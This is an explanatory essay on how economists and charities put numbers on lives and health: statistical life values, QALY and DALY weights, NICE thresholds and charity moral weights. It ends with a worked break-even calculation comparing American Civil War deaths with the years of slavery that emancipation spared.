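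A medical example supports their side. Linnerooth cites Weinstein and colleagues, who discussed how to decide whether a dialysis centre is worth its cost. Kidney patients would give all they had for it, so a society that asked only patients would spend everything on whichever disease it was considering. Weinstein and colleagues say it is better to ask whether people would pay for the centre before anyone knows who will fall ill. At that stage, each person can weigh the chance of needing it against everything else the money could buy.

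Consent has less force in the sealed-box case, and hardly any where the government is hiding the names. Those residents agree, but some would change their minds if they could see the facts. Many real risks are different. When a town approves a new road, nobody can find out which driver will skid on it in nine years' time. Broome regards that as irrelevant, because somebody will still die. But agreeing to a fair gamble whose outcome nobody can know is surely different from agreeing to a rigged one, and the loser of the fair gamble has much less to complain about.

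Jones-Lee disputed the claim that money is worthless to the dying, arguing that most people have somebody to leave it to and care what happens to those people. Linnerooth calls this criticism correct but only a matter of degree. Being able to leave money to heirs makes the compensation for death finite, but it can still be very large. In Feldman's model, a person who consumes $25,000 a year, cares strongly about her heirs and has a VSL of $5 million would need an extra $67.5 million in her estate, more than thirteen times her VSL, to be indifferent between living and dying.

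Simple arithmetic shows where such gaps come from. Take a person with no heirs for whom staying alive is worth as much as $10 million would be to her while she lived, and suppose for simplicity that each extra dollar is worth the same to her. She faces a risk of death q and gets C dollars for it, which she can enjoy only if she survives. The payment exactly compensates her when

(1 − q) × ($10 million + C) = $10 million

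| Risk of death | Payment needed | Payment ÷ risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | $10 million |
| 1 in 10 | $1.1 million | $11.1 million |
| 1 in 2 | $10 million | $20 million |
| 99 in 100 | $990 million | $1 billion |
| Certain death | No finite sum | |

In every row, she loses the same amount by dying. The price rises because she is less and less likely to live to spend the money. Linnerooth objects to the rose analogy because a rose is worth as much in the rain as in the sun, whereas money is worth less to someone who may not live to spend it. Linnerooth uses similar algebra to conclude that payments are a legitimate measure when the risks are small but misleading when they are large.

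Broome (2022), in *How to value a person's life*, restates the objection in a form that fits the table. He holds that the badness of a risk is the badness of death multiplied by its probability, so a 1 in 10,000 risk is exactly 1/10,000 as bad as death. Compensation is not proportional to probability, so it is a poor measure of how bad a risk is. But he now accepts that small payments give useful information about the value a person sets on her life, provided that nobody simply adds them up. The early argument therefore defeats the claim that a VSL is a price at which anyone would sell their life, but it leaves open whether the payment for a small risk can show how bad death is for someone.

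### Named victims and statistical ones

Schelling remarked that if a six-year-old girl with brown hair needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, people will swamp the post office with coins for her, but few will shed a tear at news that hospitals will decline without a sales tax and a few more people will die. The sum-of-payments method reproduces this preference for people in obvious danger. In the table, one person facing an even chance of death requires $10 million, while 5,000 people each facing a 1 in 10,000 chance require $5 million in total, though the expected number of deaths is 0.5 in both cases.

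Some writers defend the preference for saving identifiable people. Charles Fried, whom Linnerooth discusses, considered the argument that we can love and befriend only people we can identify, and owe justice and fairness to the rest. He objected that if a hospital uses scarce serum on today's patients instead of vaccinating, next month's patients will be just as identifiable when they arrive.

Fairness is a better reason to care how risks are spread. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that sharing a risk widely can be fairer than placing it on one person, even when the expected number of deaths is the same. In 1982 Britain's National Radiological Protection Board used compensation sums and concluded that spreading radiation deaths across the population was strongly preferable to concentrating them near the nuclear plant. Broome accepts that fairness might support the same conclusion,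 but calls the agreement a coincidence. The Board's figures rose with concentrated risk for a reason unrelated to fairness, which is that money is worth less to people who are likely to die.

### What a VSL measures

The value of a statistical life (VSL) measures the rate at which members of a group, given their incomes, beliefs and fears, would give up money for a small reduction in their own risk of death. Hubbell and Krupnick say that the VSL is "emphatically not the value of a human life". Usher calls the economists' phrase "the value of life" almost a joke, a piece of gallows humour.

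A person's VSL is far from a measure of their moral worth. In Feldman's model, people who care more about their heirs have lower VSLs, because a death that leaves their heirs well insured is less bad from their point of view. With the other settings fixed, raising the weight a person gives her heirs from 2 to 4 cuts her VSL from $1 million to $400,000, and a weight of 4.9 cuts it to zero. Nobody thinks that devotion to one's children makes one's life matter less. VSL also counts the children's loss only so far as the parent takes it into account. And an old man may pay as much as a young one to avoid the same risk, though he has far fewer years to lose, because he has less time left to spend his money.

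A VSL prices lives as well as risks. Preventing 10,000 separate 1-in-10,000 risks of death saves, on average, one real person. A government that refuses to spend more than $13.2 million on this is letting that person die so that the money can buy other things. Some people think a VSL prices only risks, and Broome dislikes the word "statistical" because it encourages that thought, as if statistical deaths were less bad than real ones.

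### Rich and poor

Income has the most obvious effect on the VSL. Suppose that the average income is $60,000 in one country and $3,000 in another, and that people in both will give up 1% of a year's income to cut their risk of death by 1 in 10,000. That is $600 in the rich country, for a VSL of $6 million, and $30 in the poor one, for a VSL of $300,000. An international fund that adds up what people will pay will value saving 10 people in the rich country at $60 million and saving 100 in the poor one at $30 million, so if it has to choose, it will save the 10.

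The same thing happens between generations. Viscusi (2020), in *The Long-Term Value of the Value of a Statistical Life*, points out that VSLs rise with income, so analysts give a higher value, before discounting, to risks borne by richer people in the future. Viscusi presents this as reassurance that the method does not shortchange later generations. It also means that a poor person alive now counts for less than a better-off descendant.

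In *The Value of Life in the Social Cost of Carbon*, Broome criticizes the Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of the damage from carbon emissions because it valued people's lives by their willingness to pay, without adjusting for income. The agency relied on the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. In the lecture, Broome notes that the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that the sum-of-payments test can favour both moving from situation B to situation A and moving back.

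The simplest remedy is to use one value for everybody, which is fair to poor people when somebody else is paying but can harm them when they pay for themselves. If the fund uses $6 million in both countries, it will save the 100. But if the poor country had to pay for its own safety and use the same figure, it would require safety measures costing up to $600 a head to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk. That is a fifth of a year's income, and its people would rather spend nearly all of the $600 on food and school fees.

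Distributional weights avoid this problem. They multiply each person's dollars by how much a dollar is worth to that person. On the common assumption that an extra dollar matters twenty times as much to someone with a twentieth of the income, the poor person's $30 counts as 20 × $30 = $600, and the two lives count equally. The same weight applies to everything else the poor person buys or gives up, so the weighting does not change her own choice between safety and food. Broome suggests finding the weights by asking what people would pay for a little more life of various kinds. If a rich person and a poor one could both lead a certain kind of life, the analyst scales their answers to give that life the same value for both. The crudest version gives a year in full health the same value everywhere.

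Even weighted payments may favour the better-off, according to *Respecting equality in economic option appraisal*, which proposes an equal value for everyone's years of life. Fleurbaey and Ponthiere (2022) reject that kind of equality in *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*. Many people feel that an extra year should count the same whoever gets it, but also that a year's value depends on what the person can do with it. Fleurbaey and Ponthiere set out three ways to define equal value precisely. Each either breaks a basic rule that better lives should count as better or implies that it doesn't matter how the extra years are distributed. They give up the universal value, but they don't think this obliges anyone to favour the rich. A government can accept that a year in poverty is worse to live through and still give the extra years first to the people whose lives are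 going worst.

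## Rates taken from judgments about illness and suffering

What people will pay depends on what they have. A rate between illness and death doesn't have to involve money, because people can say how many years of life, or how much risk of dying, they would accept to be rid of an illness. Health economists turn the answers into weights, with 1 for full health and 0 for a state as bad as being dead. A quality-adjusted life year (QALY) is a year of life multiplied by its weight, so ten years at 0.7 make seven QALYs, the same as seven years in full health. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) count losses. They add the years a person loses by dying early to the years spent ill, multiplied by a disability weight that runs the other way, from 0 for full health to 1 for death. Someone who lives for 20 years with a condition that has a weight of 0.3, and then dies ten years early, has lost

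20 × 0.3 + 10 = 16 DALYs

### Three questions about back pain

Take severe back pain that lasts for life. In the standard gamble, an interviewer offers a treatment that either cures the pain or kills the patient at once, and varies the odds until the respondent can't choose between taking it and living with the pain. This is von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom turned into an interview question. If the respondent is undecided at a 90% chance of a cure, the weight is

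0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

The time trade-off uses length of life instead of risk. The respondent compares ten years with back pain to a shorter life in full health. If eight healthy years seem just as good, the weight is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8.

In the person trade-off, respondents compare health programmes for other people. They might be asked how many people a health service would have to cure of back pain for that to be as good as preventing 1,000 deaths. A respondent who answers 20,000 is treating each case of back pain as 1,000 ÷ 20,000 = 0.05 of a death, which gives a disability weight of 0.05, or a QALY weight of 0.95.

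The answers here are invented, but one person could easily give all three, because the questions involve different considerations. Someone who hates gambling with her life will demand very good odds, which raises the weight. Someone who cares little about her last years will give them up readily, which lowers it. The person trade-off also involves fairness, since the patients who die and the patients with back pain are different people.

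### States worse than being dead

The time trade-off in its simple form can't go below zero, because the most a respondent can give up is all ten years. Yet some people say they would rather die than spend ten years in extreme pain, unable to wash or dress. For them the interviewer puts ten healthy years in front of the ten bad ones and asks how many healthy years alone would be as good as the whole sequence. If the answer is four, then

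10 + 10 × weight = 4, so the weight is −0.6

Most British weights are based on EQ-5D, a questionnaire that covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Its current version has five levels of severity for each, giving 3,125 possible health states. For *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), researchers interviewed 1,200 adults, who each valued ten states, and used a statistical model to estimate weights for the states nobody had been asked about. The worst state had a weight of −0.567, almost the same as the −0.594 in the weights from the 1990s.

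The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Interviewers in the 1990s asked people to compare immediate death with ten years of life that began in the bad state and ended in good health. A respondent who would accept only three months of the bad state in return for nine and three-quarter healthy years gave it a weight of −9.75 ÷ 0.25 = −39. The analysts rescaled such answers so that none fell below −1. *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), an English study, put the worst state at only −0.285 and rated 5.1% of states worse than being dead, against more than a third in the older set. NICE, which decides which treatments England's health service should fund, refused to use those weights after outside reviewers questioned the data. So there is good evidence that many people think some states are worse than death, but much weaker evidence about how much worse.

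Negative weights have odd consequences. A drug that keeps a patient alive for a year in the worst state counts as a loss of 0.567 QALYs. A drug that returns the patient to full health for that year gains 1.567 QALYs, which is more than the 1 QALY gained by giving a healthy year to someone who would otherwise be dead.

### Ratings against rationing choices

In 1990 Oregon tried to rank treatments for its public health insurance by cost-effectiveness. Its first list put capping teeth above surgery for appendicitis, and a public outcry followed. Peter Ubel and colleagues thought the ratings behind such lists might be the problem. In *Individual Utilities Are Inconsistent with Rationing Choices* (1996), they compared people's ratings of health conditions with similar people's choices about which patients to treat. When choosing, people gave far more weight to saving lives than the ratings implied.

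Someone with a bad back might sincerely say that she would run a 10% risk of death to cure it. Her answer implies that curing ten bad backs does as much good as saving one life, yet few people would let a patient die to cure ten backs. Under the three premises that McCarthy and colleagues used to get from one person's risks to a whole society, the gamble she would accept also determines how to weigh the ten backs against the patient's life. So either she misjudged the gamble, or she rejects one of those premises when other people's lives are at stake.

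However, social judgments don't always favour longer life. According to the Office of Health Economics commentary *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, many people who consider end-of-life care from society's point of view would rather improve patients' quality of life than extend their lives. No simple correction, such as multiplying every life saved by ten, would make ratings match both findings.

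### The Global Burden of Disease study

The Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the DALYs lost to every major illness, first took its disability weights in the 1990s from panels of health professionals, who answered two kinds of person trade-off question. The first asked how many blind people would have to get an extra year of life to equal an extra year for 1,000 healthy people. An answer of 2,500 implies that a year of blind life is worth 1,000 ÷ 2,500 = 0.4 of a healthy one, so blindness has a disability weight of 0.6. The second asked how many blind people would have to get their sight back for a year to equal the same extra year for 1,000 healthy people. An answer of 1,667 gives the same weight, since 1,000 ÷ 1,667 = 0.6. Panel members whose two answers implied different weights had to reconcile them.

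Trude Arnesen and Erik Nord criticized this procedure in *The Value of DALY Life* (1999). Suppose a panel member believes that an extra year matters as much for a blind person as for anyone else. She answers 1,000 to the question about extending life, which makes the weight of blindness zero. To be consistent, she must then say that restoring sight is worth nothing. Most people believe both that blind people's lives matter equally and that curing blindness is a great good, but the procedure did not let panel members express both beliefs.

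The study's 2010 edition dropped the panels, partly because of such objections and partly because a few professionals represent the world's population poorly. In *Common Values in Assessing Health Outcomes from Disease and Injury* (2012), Joshua Salomon and colleagues used answers from more than 30,000 people, gathered through household surveys in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru and Tanzania, a telephone survey in the United States and an open web survey. Each respondent read short descriptions of two people and said which was healthier. The gap in health between the two states was taken to be large if nearly everyone picked the same person and small if opinion split evenly. A statistical model turned thousands of these splits into distances between states.

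Paired comparisons don't include death, so they can't show where death belongs on the scale. To place it, the researchers asked some of the web respondents whether it was better to prevent 1,000 rapid deaths or a larger number of lifelong illnesses. The rate between illness and death therefore still came from a person trade-off, although respondents no longer had to compare the lives of disabled and healthy people.

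The weight of blindness fell from 0.6 to about 0.2, so preventing five years of blindness went from being worth three years of healthy life to being worth about one. The weight fell because respondents had answered a question about health, and a blind person can be perfectly healthy in the ordinary sense of the word. It did not fall because blindness had become easier to live with.

### The objection from disability

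Arnesen and Nord's complaint applies to QALYs as well. Suppose an operation would give either of two patients 20 more years of life, but one of them is blind, so each of that patient's years is weighted at 0.8. Saving the sighted patient gains 20 QALYs and saving the blind one gains 16. If the hospital can afford only one operation and wants the most QALYs, it will let the blind patient die. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, since the patient first suffers the disability and then gets lower priority for treatment because of it. Since 2010, American law has barred Medicare, the public insurance for older people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold that discounts a life because of disability.

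Defenders of QALYs say the weights rate states of health and imply nothing about the worth of the people in them. This is a good answer when a doctor compares two treatments for the same patient, but it fails in the case of the two operations, where the hospital uses the ratings to choose between people.

Defenders have a stronger argument against raising the weight of a year of blind life to 1. The blind patient would then gain a full 20 QALYs, but an operation that restores sight would gain none. The value of a year of blind life and the value of curing blindness for a year always add up to 1, so raising one lowers the other. The same problem arises if economists base the weights on the ratings of disabled people, who tend to rate their own lives higher than outsiders do. Using those ratings gives more weight to saving disabled people's lives but less to the treatments some of them want.

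One solution is to count every extra year of life equally, whoever gets it, and to score improvements in quality separately. Nord has proposed versions of this, and some American analysts report such a figure alongside the QALY. The hospital then has no reason to prefer the sighted patient. The drawback is that a drug that adds a year of agony scores the same as one that adds a year of comfort. That seems acceptable when deciding whose life to save, where the objection to the QALY is decisive. But it would be a bad rule for choosing between two drugs for one patient, because using the ordinary QALY there isn't unjust in this way.

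England will soon use weights that rate life with illness higher. The average weight across all health states is 0.137 in the old British set and 0.322 in the new one. If the weight of a patient's condition rises from 0.3 to 0.5, an extra year in that condition counts for more, but the gain from a year's cure falls from 0.7 to 0.5. Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo (2026), in *Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England*, reran 39 of NICE's past decisions with the new weights. The QALYs gained from cancer drugs, which mostly extend life, rose by 12.5% on average. For treatments outside cancer that improve life without extending it, the QALYs gained fell by 37.5% and the cost of each QALY rose by 61.4%. NICE confirmed on 27 August 2026 that it would adopt the new weights, as Lamb (2026) reports for the drug industry's trade association in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*.

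### What England pays for a QALY

A health service can use rates between illnesses to compare how much good treatments do, but it also needs a limit on what it will pay for that good. For most of its history, NICE recommended medicines that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, a range it had not derived from evidence. In December 2025 it announced a rise to £25,000 to £35,000, which took effect in April 2026. A drug that adds half a QALY for an extra £15,000 costs £30,000 per QALY, so it has moved from the top of the range to the middle. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines a year as a result. The change applies only to its technology appraisals, and the range for very rare diseases is still £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY.

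The threshold is a government decision about spending, not a measure of what a year of life is worth. The health service could spend the same money on other care. Karl Claxton and colleagues estimated in 2015 that its existing work produced a QALY for about £13,000. At that rate, when it buys a drug at £35,000 per QALY, other patients lose about 2.7 QALYs for each one the drug provides.

### Asking people in Ghana and Kenya

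Charities that work in poor countries need a direct rate between lives and income. The same donation could pay for bednets that prevent a child's death from malaria or go in cash to families who live on a dollar a day. The charity evaluator GiveWell had relied on the judgment of its own staff. Its *Research on Moral Weights* (2019) explains how it paid the research organisation IDinsight to survey people like those the money is meant to help. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods to Benefit–Cost Analysis* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey, which covered 1,820 poor people in Ghana and Kenya, whose average consumption was $329 a year.

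One part of the survey measured the value of a statistical life. Respondents imagined a disease that would kill 20 people in 1,000 over ten years, and said how much they would pay, in instalments, for a medicine that cut the risk by 5 in 1,000. The average was $393 in dollars adjusted for local prices. Dividing that by 0.005 gives about $79,000 per life, more than double the figure predicted by economists' preferred method of scaling down estimates from rich countries. But respondents had the usual trouble with small probabilities. Those who were first offered a risk reduction twice as large would pay only about one and a half times as much as those who were first offered the smaller one, and only about a third of respondents knew that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than 2 in 1,000.

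In the other part, respondents decided for their community. A typical choice was to save six young children and give $1,000 each to five families, or to save five children and give $1,000 each to ten families. If respondents kept choosing the extra child, interviewers raised the number of families receiving cash to as many as 10,000, for a total of $10 million. About 54% of respondents switched to cash, and 8% always chose it. The other 38% always chose the extra child, including 52% of respondents in Ghana and 24% in Kenya.

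The researchers estimated from these answers that a child's life was worth 91 cash transfers, or $91,000. Their statistical model assumes that everyone has the same constant rate, so it included the 38% who had offered no rate in the average. Without a price at which these people would switch, that average can be nearly anything. The estimate was 15 transfers in Kenya and 201 in Ghana, with enormous margins of error. A median would be safer because the middle respondent, ranked by how much cash they would demand, is someone who switched.

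Some of those who refused told interviewers that no amount of money can match the value of a life. Their answers look like lexical priority, but later pilots give reason to doubt that reading. In 2025, about a quarter of respondents in Kenya still refused any number of transfers in place of a child's life, despite new techniques meant to make answers more realistic, according to IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods*. Nearly everyone refused when the choice was between cash for others and a young woman's access to contraception. Respondents knew that contraceptives have a market price, so those who refused any sum were probably objecting to the question, or to taking something away from a particular woman. Some of those who refused to trade a child's life may have been doing the same.

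### GiveWell, Coefficient Giving and the Happier Lives Institute

GiveWell (2025) sets the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year at 1. On this scale, preventing a newborn's death counts for 84, a five-year-old's for 134 and a forty-year-old's for 86, and averting a year of full disability counts for 2.3. GiveWell set the overall level by combining the IDinsight survey with staff judgments, and based the differences by age mainly on a survey of about 70 large donors. It says the result is unsatisfactory and lacks a clear rationale.

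With these numbers it can compare very different programmes. Preventing 100 deaths of one-year-olds, at 127 each, is worth 12,700 units. Curing 100 children of clubfoot for 50 years, at a disability weight of 0.237, is worth

100 × 50 × 0.237 × 2.3 = about 2,725 units

Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, starts from income. It uses distributional weights, so a dollar counts 100 times as much for someone who earns $500 a year as for someone who earns $50,000. Mathematically, the value of an income is its natural logarithm. The unit is a dollar given to the person on $50,000, and on this scale doubling anyone's income for a year is worth

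$50,000 × ln 2 = about $34,700

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, used to value a year of healthy life (one DALY averted) at $50,000. It later doubled this to $100,000, or about 2.9 doublings of income. GiveWell's figure of 2.3 doublings is close, but the two aren't independent, because Open Philanthropy chose its number partly to avoid straying far from GiveWell's. In 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered its standard for grants from about 2,000 times the value of a dollar to about 1,000 times, because it expects to have more money to give. It still values a healthy year at $100,000 whoever gets it, but will now pay up to $100 for one instead of $50.

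The Happier Lives Institute, a research group that recommends charities, measures everything by how satisfied people say they are. Its unit, the wellbeing-adjusted life year or WELLBY, is a one-point rise on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. The institute calculates that StrongMinds, a charity that treats depression with group therapy, spends $45 and produces 1.80 WELLBYs per person, or 40 WELLBYs per $1,000.

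Valuing a death on this scale requires a neutral point, the level of satisfaction at which being alive is no better for someone than being dead. If a child would have lived another 60 years at 5 out of 10, the loss from her death is 300 WELLBYs with the neutral point at 0, 180 with it at 2, and zero with it at 5. The value also depends on why death is bad. On one view, the child loses all the happiness she would have had. Another view discounts that loss because a small child has only weak psychological ties to the adult she would become. Followers of Epicurus think death is no loss to the person who dies, so on their view only the family's grief counts. The institute has put that grief at about 7 WELLBYs per death.

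### How far the rankings move

Suppose the same money could either prevent one small child's death or double 100 people's consumption for a year. Saving the child is better if preventing the death has more than 100 times the weight of doubling one person's consumption for a year. The table gives weights from GiveWell's staff in 2019, the two parts of the IDinsight survey, GiveWell today, and Happier Lives Institute's *Estimating moral weights* (2020), which used two views of why death is bad.

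| Source of the weight | Doublings of consumption per child's life | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell staff, 2019 | 47 | Income |
| Happier Lives Institute, discounting weak ties to the future | 50 | Income |
| GiveWell today, ages one to four | 127 | Life |
| Survey, payments for medicine | 143 | Life |
| Happier Lives Institute, counting the whole future | 240 | Life |
| Survey, choices between programmes | 318 | Life |

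The method of averaging also affects the result. The institute's 240 is an average of many possible ratios. Dividing the average value of a life saved by the average value of a doubling, from the same model, gives 140. The second calculation is the right one for choosing between programmes because it compares the good that each can be expected to do. A few cases in which extra income does almost no good can make an average of ratios enormous.

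The effect of changing these values on a ranking of real charities depends on how close the charities were to begin with. IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* concluded that adopting the survey's values in full would substantially reorder GiveWell's top charities, in favour of those that save young children. GiveWell moved only part of the way towards those values, and its recommended funding for 2019 hardly changed. GiveWell has also calculated the effect of doubling the weight it gives to income. A life-saving programme that now does ten times as much good as cash transfers would rise to 12 times, since children who survive malaria campaigns also earn more later. A programme to raise incomes would rise from six times to 12, so the two would tie.

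Evaluators who use the same unit can still rank charities differently. GiveWell's analysis in WELLBYs gave bednets 70 per $1,000 and StrongMinds 17, while the Happier Lives Institute gives StrongMinds 40. In the institute's earlier comparisons, bednets came out ahead if death deprives a child of her whole future and the neutral point is low, and therapy came out ahead if death is no loss to the child. More recently, the institute accepted that revised assumptions about how bednets improve survivors' lives would put the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes them, roughly level with its top charities, though it considers the evidence too weak to rely on. Better data could narrow the disagreement about survivors, but evaluators would still have to choose a neutral point and a view about death, and either choice can reverse the ranking.

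## The American Civil War worked through: deaths against years of slavery

Charity evaluators can compare a child's death with a family's poverty because surveys and staff judgments have supplied a weight. Nobody has surveyed people on how many years of life a year of slavery is worth. We can still run the calculation backwards and ask how bad a year of slavery must be for the Civil War to come out even. The answer is the break-even weight, measured in lost years of life:

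break-even weight = (deaths × years of life lost per death) ÷ (people freed × years of slavery each was spared)

Suppose that 750,000 people died and that each lost 40 years, which is roughly what a man in his early twenties could then expect to have left. The war cost 30 million years of life. It freed 4 million people, so if slavery would otherwise have lasted T more years, the break-even weight is

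30 million ÷ (4 million × T) = 7.5 ÷ T

If T is 10, the break-even weight is 0.75, which means the years of slavery avoided outweigh the deaths only if a year of slavery is more than three quarters as bad as losing a year of life. If T is 20, the break-even weight falls to 0.375.

With T at 40, the result is 0.1875, the 18.75% that caused the quarrel on LessWrong. Dividing deaths by people freed, without counting years, amounts to assuming that each freed person was spared as many years of slavery as each dead person lost of life. If T is below 7.5, the weight rises above 1, and a year of slavery would have to be worse than a year of being dead. Some people rate the worst illnesses as worse than being dead, so this isn't absurd in itself.

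### The number of dead

For more than a century, historians put the death toll at about 618,000. The Union count, 360,222, came from regimental records, supplemented by pension claims from widows and orphans. The Confederate count, 258,000, was closer to a guess. One former Union officer counted 94,000 battle deaths from incomplete reports. Another added 164,000 deaths from disease and accidents, assuming that these killed Confederate soldiers at the same rate as Union ones. In *A Census-Based Count of the Civil War Dead*, Hacker (2011) questions this assumption because Confederate soldiers came mostly from the countryside, had less immunity to the diseases of army camps, and were short of food, clothing and medicine.

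Hacker used the census instead. In peacetime, the gap between men's and women's death rates from one census to the next is fairly steady, but between 1860 and 1870 far more men than usual disappeared from the count. From that excess, Hacker estimated that the war killed about 750,000 men, with a probable range of 650,000 to 850,000. The estimate includes men who died of wounds or illness after leaving the army and men who died in guerrilla raids. It excludes perhaps 80,000 soldiers who would have died in those years anyway. Both choices are appropriate for calculating how many deaths the war caused.

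Hacker had only a 1% sample of the census. *New Estimates of US Civil War mortality from full-census records* (Barceló, Jensen and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to the complete returns and estimated 698,000 deaths, with a range of about 647,000 to 749,000. This estimate is better because it removes most of the sampling error.

None of these figures includes civilians who died of disease. The historian James Downs objected that they miss people who had just escaped slavery. Many fled to Union camps, caught the illnesses that were killing the soldiers there, and died in huge numbers. A rough nineteenth-century estimate put the deaths of former slaves from smallpox alone at 60,000. Downs thinks counting all these deaths would probably take the total over a million. Hacker agrees that many died but says the census can't show how many, because his method infers men's war deaths by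 comparing men with women, and women were dying in these camps too. James McPherson, in a commentary printed with Hacker's article, says that death rates in the camps may have reached 25%. McPherson had once guessed that 50,000 civilians died in the South, and was disconcerted to see other people quote the guess as fact.

| Deaths | T = 5 years | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 618,000 | 1.24 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
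| 698,000 | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| 750,000 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Doubling the deaths doubles the break-even weight, and doubling T halves it. T is the input we know least about, so it matters most to the result. The longest T in the table is eight times the shortest, while the highest death toll is 1.6 times the lowest. Thirteen years of work on the census have changed the result less than raising T from 10 to 12 would.

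The break-even weight also depends on when the years fall. The soldiers' lost years stretch over four decades, while the years of slavery come sooner if T is short. Many health economists discount a future year of life by about 3% for each year of delay. Discounting at this rate lowers the break-even weight from 0.75 to 0.51 for T = 10, and from 0.38 to 0.29 for T = 20. People dispute whether a year of somebody's life matters less because it comes later, and the remaining figures leave discounting out.

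### How long slavery would have lasted

Historical records can't establish T, because it is how much longer slavery would have lasted without the war. Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888, 23 years after the American war ended. If the United States had kept slavery as long as Brazil did, the break-even weight would be about 0.33.

The prices slaveholders paid also suggest how long they expected slavery to last. Hornbeck and Logan's *One Giant Leap* (2025), a study of the economics of emancipation, puts the yearly profit from an enslaved person at about $30. At 7% interest, a buyer who expected that profit to continue forever would pay about $430, while one who expected abolition in ten years would pay only about $210. The average price in 1860 was about $750. Buyers also expected cotton prices to rise, which explains part of the difference, but profits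 would have had to average $107 a year for ten years to justify paying $750. People with their own money at stake evidently expected slavery to last well past 1870, and it ended sooner only because of the war.

Multiplying 4 million people by T years gives the right total only if births would have matched deaths, keeping the enslaved population at 4 million. In fact, it had been growing by about 2% a year. The table compares three ways of counting, all with 750,000 war deaths. The first uses an assumed death rate of 2% a year for the people alive at emancipation.

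| Years slavery would have lasted | Counting only people already alive | Steady population of 4 million | Population growing 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Counting births hardly changes the break-even weight over ten years, but more than halves it over forty. Including them raises a philosophical difficulty, however, because the war changed who married whom and when, so most of the children born free in the 1870s would never have existed without it. Emancipation did not rescue those particular children from slavery, though it meant that the children who were born were free. Someone who thinks that a benefit must make a particular person better off has to use the first column. But most people would find it strange to ignore future children, since a law that freed everyone then alive but kept slavery for those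 born later would look perfect by that standard.

The weight given to a year spared from slavery also depends on what replaced slavery. Southern states soon restricted where Black people could live and work, and landowners cheated many of them of their pay. Many freed people spent those years sharecropping under these laws. The weight should therefore reflect the difference between slavery and the freedom people actually got, which is smaller than the difference between slavery and full citizenship.

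### Two attempts to put a price on slavery

Hornbeck and Logan wanted to show that slavery was an economic failure as well as a moral one. Enslavers, they argue, counted what enslaved people produced and what it cost to keep them, and ignored the much larger cost to the people themselves. To price that cost, they borrowed the value of a statistical life (VSL), which economists derive from the pay people demand for small risks of death. A free farming household in the South earned about $40 a year per person from its labour, and a typical VSL is 100 to 200 times annual income. Taking 150 times gives

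$40 × 150 = $6,000

The estimate puts the yearly cost of slavery to each enslaved person at $420, which is a year's interest on $6,000 at 7%. Subtracting $60, the yearly value of what an enslaved person produced, leaves $360. Multiplied by 4 million enslaved people, this comes to $1.44 billion a year, or 35% of the country's GDP in 1860.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. A multiple of 100 gives 21% of GDP, and a multiple of 200 gives 48%. Basing the VSL on the average American income of $130 gives 125%. Two narrower measures leave out the VSL. After the war, landowners had to offer about two and a half times the ordinary wage for gang labour, the system under which enslaved people had worked the cotton fields, and most freed people still refused. That puts the yearly cost of the labour alone at $100 and the gain from emancipation at about 4% of GDP. Adding $80 for the hours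 outside work, which enslaved people did not control either, raises the gain to 12%.

The 35% figure rests on the assumption that being enslaved is as bad as being killed, so it can't be used to compare the two. The $420 charged for each year of slavery is the yearly interest on the entire value of a life, which gives slavery a weight of 1 relative to death. Hornbeck and Logan acknowledge that the true cost could be higher or lower. They defend the $420 by saying that people would often risk death for freedom, even if they would not often prefer death to slavery. But someone who would risk death to escape slavery, yet prefers slavery to certain death, gives slavery a weight between 0 and 1.

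Because the VSL depends on income, it also creates a problem when we compare the enslaved with the soldiers. If we valued soldiers' lives using an average income of $130 and enslaved people's lives using $40, each soldier would count more than three times as much, even before we considered how bad slavery was. Using the same income for everyone removes this bias, and income then cancels out of the comparison.

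The other attempt concerns slavery today. Reed, Roe and colleagues (2018), in *The economic and social costs of modern slavery*, a report for Britain's Home Office, estimated the average cost at £328,720 per victim, against £3.2 million for a homicide. The typical case in the report lasted nine months, or two years for domestic servants, so the figures compare a short captivity with the loss of a whole life and don't show that slavery is a tenth as bad as death.

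Most of the £328,720 is for physical and emotional harm, which the report measures in lost quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) at about £70,000 each. The average victim loses nearly four healthy years. For a captivity of nine months, that would make a year of slavery about five times as bad as losing a year of life. This odd result arises because most of the harm comes after release. The report assumes that victims have depression during captivity and for five years afterwards, anxiety for three years afterwards, and fear for a little over one.

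That aftermath doesn't belong in the break-even weight. People who left slavery in 1865 carried its effects with them, and emancipation could spare them only the further years in bondage. For those years, the report's own yearly losses are

0.396 (depression) + 0.133 (anxiety) + 0.030 (fear) = 0.559

Adding the losses from each condition may overstate the total, because a person who already has depression may have less wellbeing left to lose to anxiety. If each condition instead removes a share of the wellbeing left after the others, the total loss is 0.49.

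Neither number includes the loss of liberty. Reed and colleagues say that QALYs do not capture freedom, autonomy or relationships, so the calculation treats slavery as a set of illnesses. A contented slave in good health would count as having lost nothing. The estimates also rest on what four police officers and 17 support workers remembered as typical, and they had met only people who had got out of slavery.

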